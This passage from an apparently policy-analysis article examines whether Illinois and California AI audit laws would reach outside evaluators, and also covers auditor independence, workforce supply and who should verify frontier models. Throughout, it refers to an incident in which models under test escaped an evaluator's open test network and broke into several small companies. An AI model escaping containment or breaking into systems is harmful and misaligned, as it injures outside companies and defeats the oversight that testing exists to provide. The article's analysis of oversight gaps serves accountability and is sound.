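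Two of the signatories had already made a more specific promise. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its staff and systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Anthropic has since brought in a team from METR and hired Accenture to supply another, and in November OpenAI announced deep access for four evaluators. It is less clear what the other signatories have done about their external auditors.

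Embedded evaluators can see much more of a developer than earlier testers could, but the fault at Irregular was on the evaluator's side. A METR team inside Anthropic could ask for proof that an outside test network is sealed. To verify that proof, the team would need access to the outside firm's machines, which Anthropic can offer only if its contract with that firm allows it.

### Would an audit reach the evaluator's network?

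An auditor in Illinois would start with the developer's documents, but two parts of the Act could extend the audit beyond them. First, the developer's framework must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Second, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make sure that employees and contractors, arguably including outside evaluators, implement them.

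The auditor could therefore ask who at Anthropic was responsible for the network at Irregular and what evidence that person had. Even without visiting Irregular, a careful auditor would have noticed how much Anthropic relied on its supplier and might have recommended a check.

The auditor would need to visit the supplier to find the open connection itself. The Act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention suppliers' premises, and its penalties apply only to developers. A contract could solve this problem. OpenAI's standard supplier terms already let it send an auditor of its choice to inspect a supplier's records and facilities. If those terms apply to its evaluators, OpenAI could send its Illinois auditor to inspect them, though the Act doesn't require it to.

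A developer could also object that an open test network is unrelated to catastrophic risk because the models broke into only a few small companies. This argument is weak, since a more capable model with the same connection could do far more damage. But the objection may still succeed, because the developer writes the framework.

Illinois could close much of this gap by also requiring each framework to explain how the developer verifies that tests run by others are contained. The auditor would then have to check whether the developer follows its procedure, and the developer would have to get evidence from its evaluators. The rule would reach small firms through their contracts, without a separate licensing system.

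Irregular probably would not have appeared in California's registry. It fits the law's broad definition of an "AI auditor" because it assesses models for others, but it would have to register only if it wanted to perform a covered audit. A covered audit checks controls that state law requires, which is different from measuring how well a model hacks.

Registration would also have revealed little about the evaluator's network. A registered auditor supplies its name, contact details, certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure that refers to the standards it uses. It does not have to describe the security of its test machines. The registry publishes the information auditors supply, but the law does not require the agency to verify it. Individuals, including people who work at a company that a model has broken into, can report misconduct through the agency's website,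 but only if the evaluator is registered.

SB 813 is more promising because the agency can decide that letting a model escape counts as a lapse in cybersecurity. That phrase would more naturally suggest letting an intruder in, so the agency should make its interpretation explicit before 2028. It may also have to address the designation criteria, which concern a model "in operation" and might not cover tests of an unreleased one. Since designation is voluntary, Irregular could lose it and continue testing.

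### Enough auditors, or the same few?

The number of people needed depends heavily on how deep the audits are. Suppose ten developers each need an audit every year. If four people can do one in two months, all ten take about seven person-years. If each audit takes eight people six months, the total is 40 person-years, which would occupy most of METR's staff of fewer than 50. These figures are only illustrative, but today's workforce looks large enough only for shallow audits.

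Large accounting and consulting firms could supply many of the missing people. Illinois accepts an auditor that has experience contracting with technical experts, so an accounting firm can lead the audit and hire specialists for the difficult parts. But if three accounting firms shared the ten audits and all hired the same specialist company to inspect test networks, all ten developers would still depend on that company's work.

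The independence rules could further reduce the supply of auditors. Illinois forbids a "financial interest" between auditor and developer but does not define the term. If it means only shares and loans, Irregular could audit a developer that also pays it for hacking tests. If it includes other business between them, most experienced evaluators would have to choose between testing a company and auditing it. The broader reading would protect better against bias but make qualified auditors much scarcer.

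Even an evaluator that takes no fees can raise this problem. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished on a California state senator's website. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. California's verifiers must have no "operational dependence" on the company they assess. The agency will have to decide whether an auditor can meet that condition while relying on the company's own model to read the evidence.

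New demand for auditors could also pull people away from testing. An expert who can judge whether a test network is sealed can probably build a sealed network too, and compulsory audits may offer steadier work. Evaluators would then have fewer people to do the checks that the audits are supposed to verify. To avoid this, lawmakers could phase in deeper audits as more people qualify, starting with the developers that run the most dangerous tests.

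### Who should do the checking

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that developers have mostly reported on themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift towards independent verification. Requiring audits of every developer also helps careful developers, who would otherwise pay for audits while their competitors went without.

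The main objection is that auditors lack an agreed standard. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that this made AB 1405 premature, and that a registry without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Illinois requires "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI. Bennett's objection is strong if an auditor has to decide whether a model is safe, but weaker if the auditor only has to find out whether a company kept a specific promise, such as a promise to check a network before a test.

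The case for approved private verifiers is that they can hire experts and change their methods faster than a government can. The state would set the conditions and remove bad verifiers. Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the bill's source, supports this model. The objection is that verifiers compete for business from the companies they judge, so a lenient one may win more of it. Legal protection for certified models would make this worse, because both the developer and its verifier would gain from an easy certificate, while injured outsiders would find it harder to win compensation. California was right to drop that protection. But unless developers are offered it or required to be audited, they may have little reason to hire verifiers.

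Government institutes don't need developers' fees and can use classified information in their tests. The United States already has a voluntary arrangement, ordered by Trump in June 2026, for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring. Limited capacity is a problem, but conflicting aims may be a bigger one. A government that wants its companies to lead the world in AI may hesitate to publish a result that would delay one of their products. Public testers need outside inspection too, as the UK AI Security Institute's July incident showed.

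Leaving the matter to contracts and insurers would be quickest, and their terms can be more precise than any statute is likely to be. A contract can require a particular connection test before a particular run, and the companies can change the wording next month if the technology changes. An insurer can refuse cover until the evaluator installs a second barrier. The objection is that the people who write these terms are mostly protecting themselves. Anthropic could have asked Irregular for a connection test and did not, and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had no part in the negotiations. An insurer might help those companies indirectly, but only if a law or a developer requires cover for harm to outsiders.
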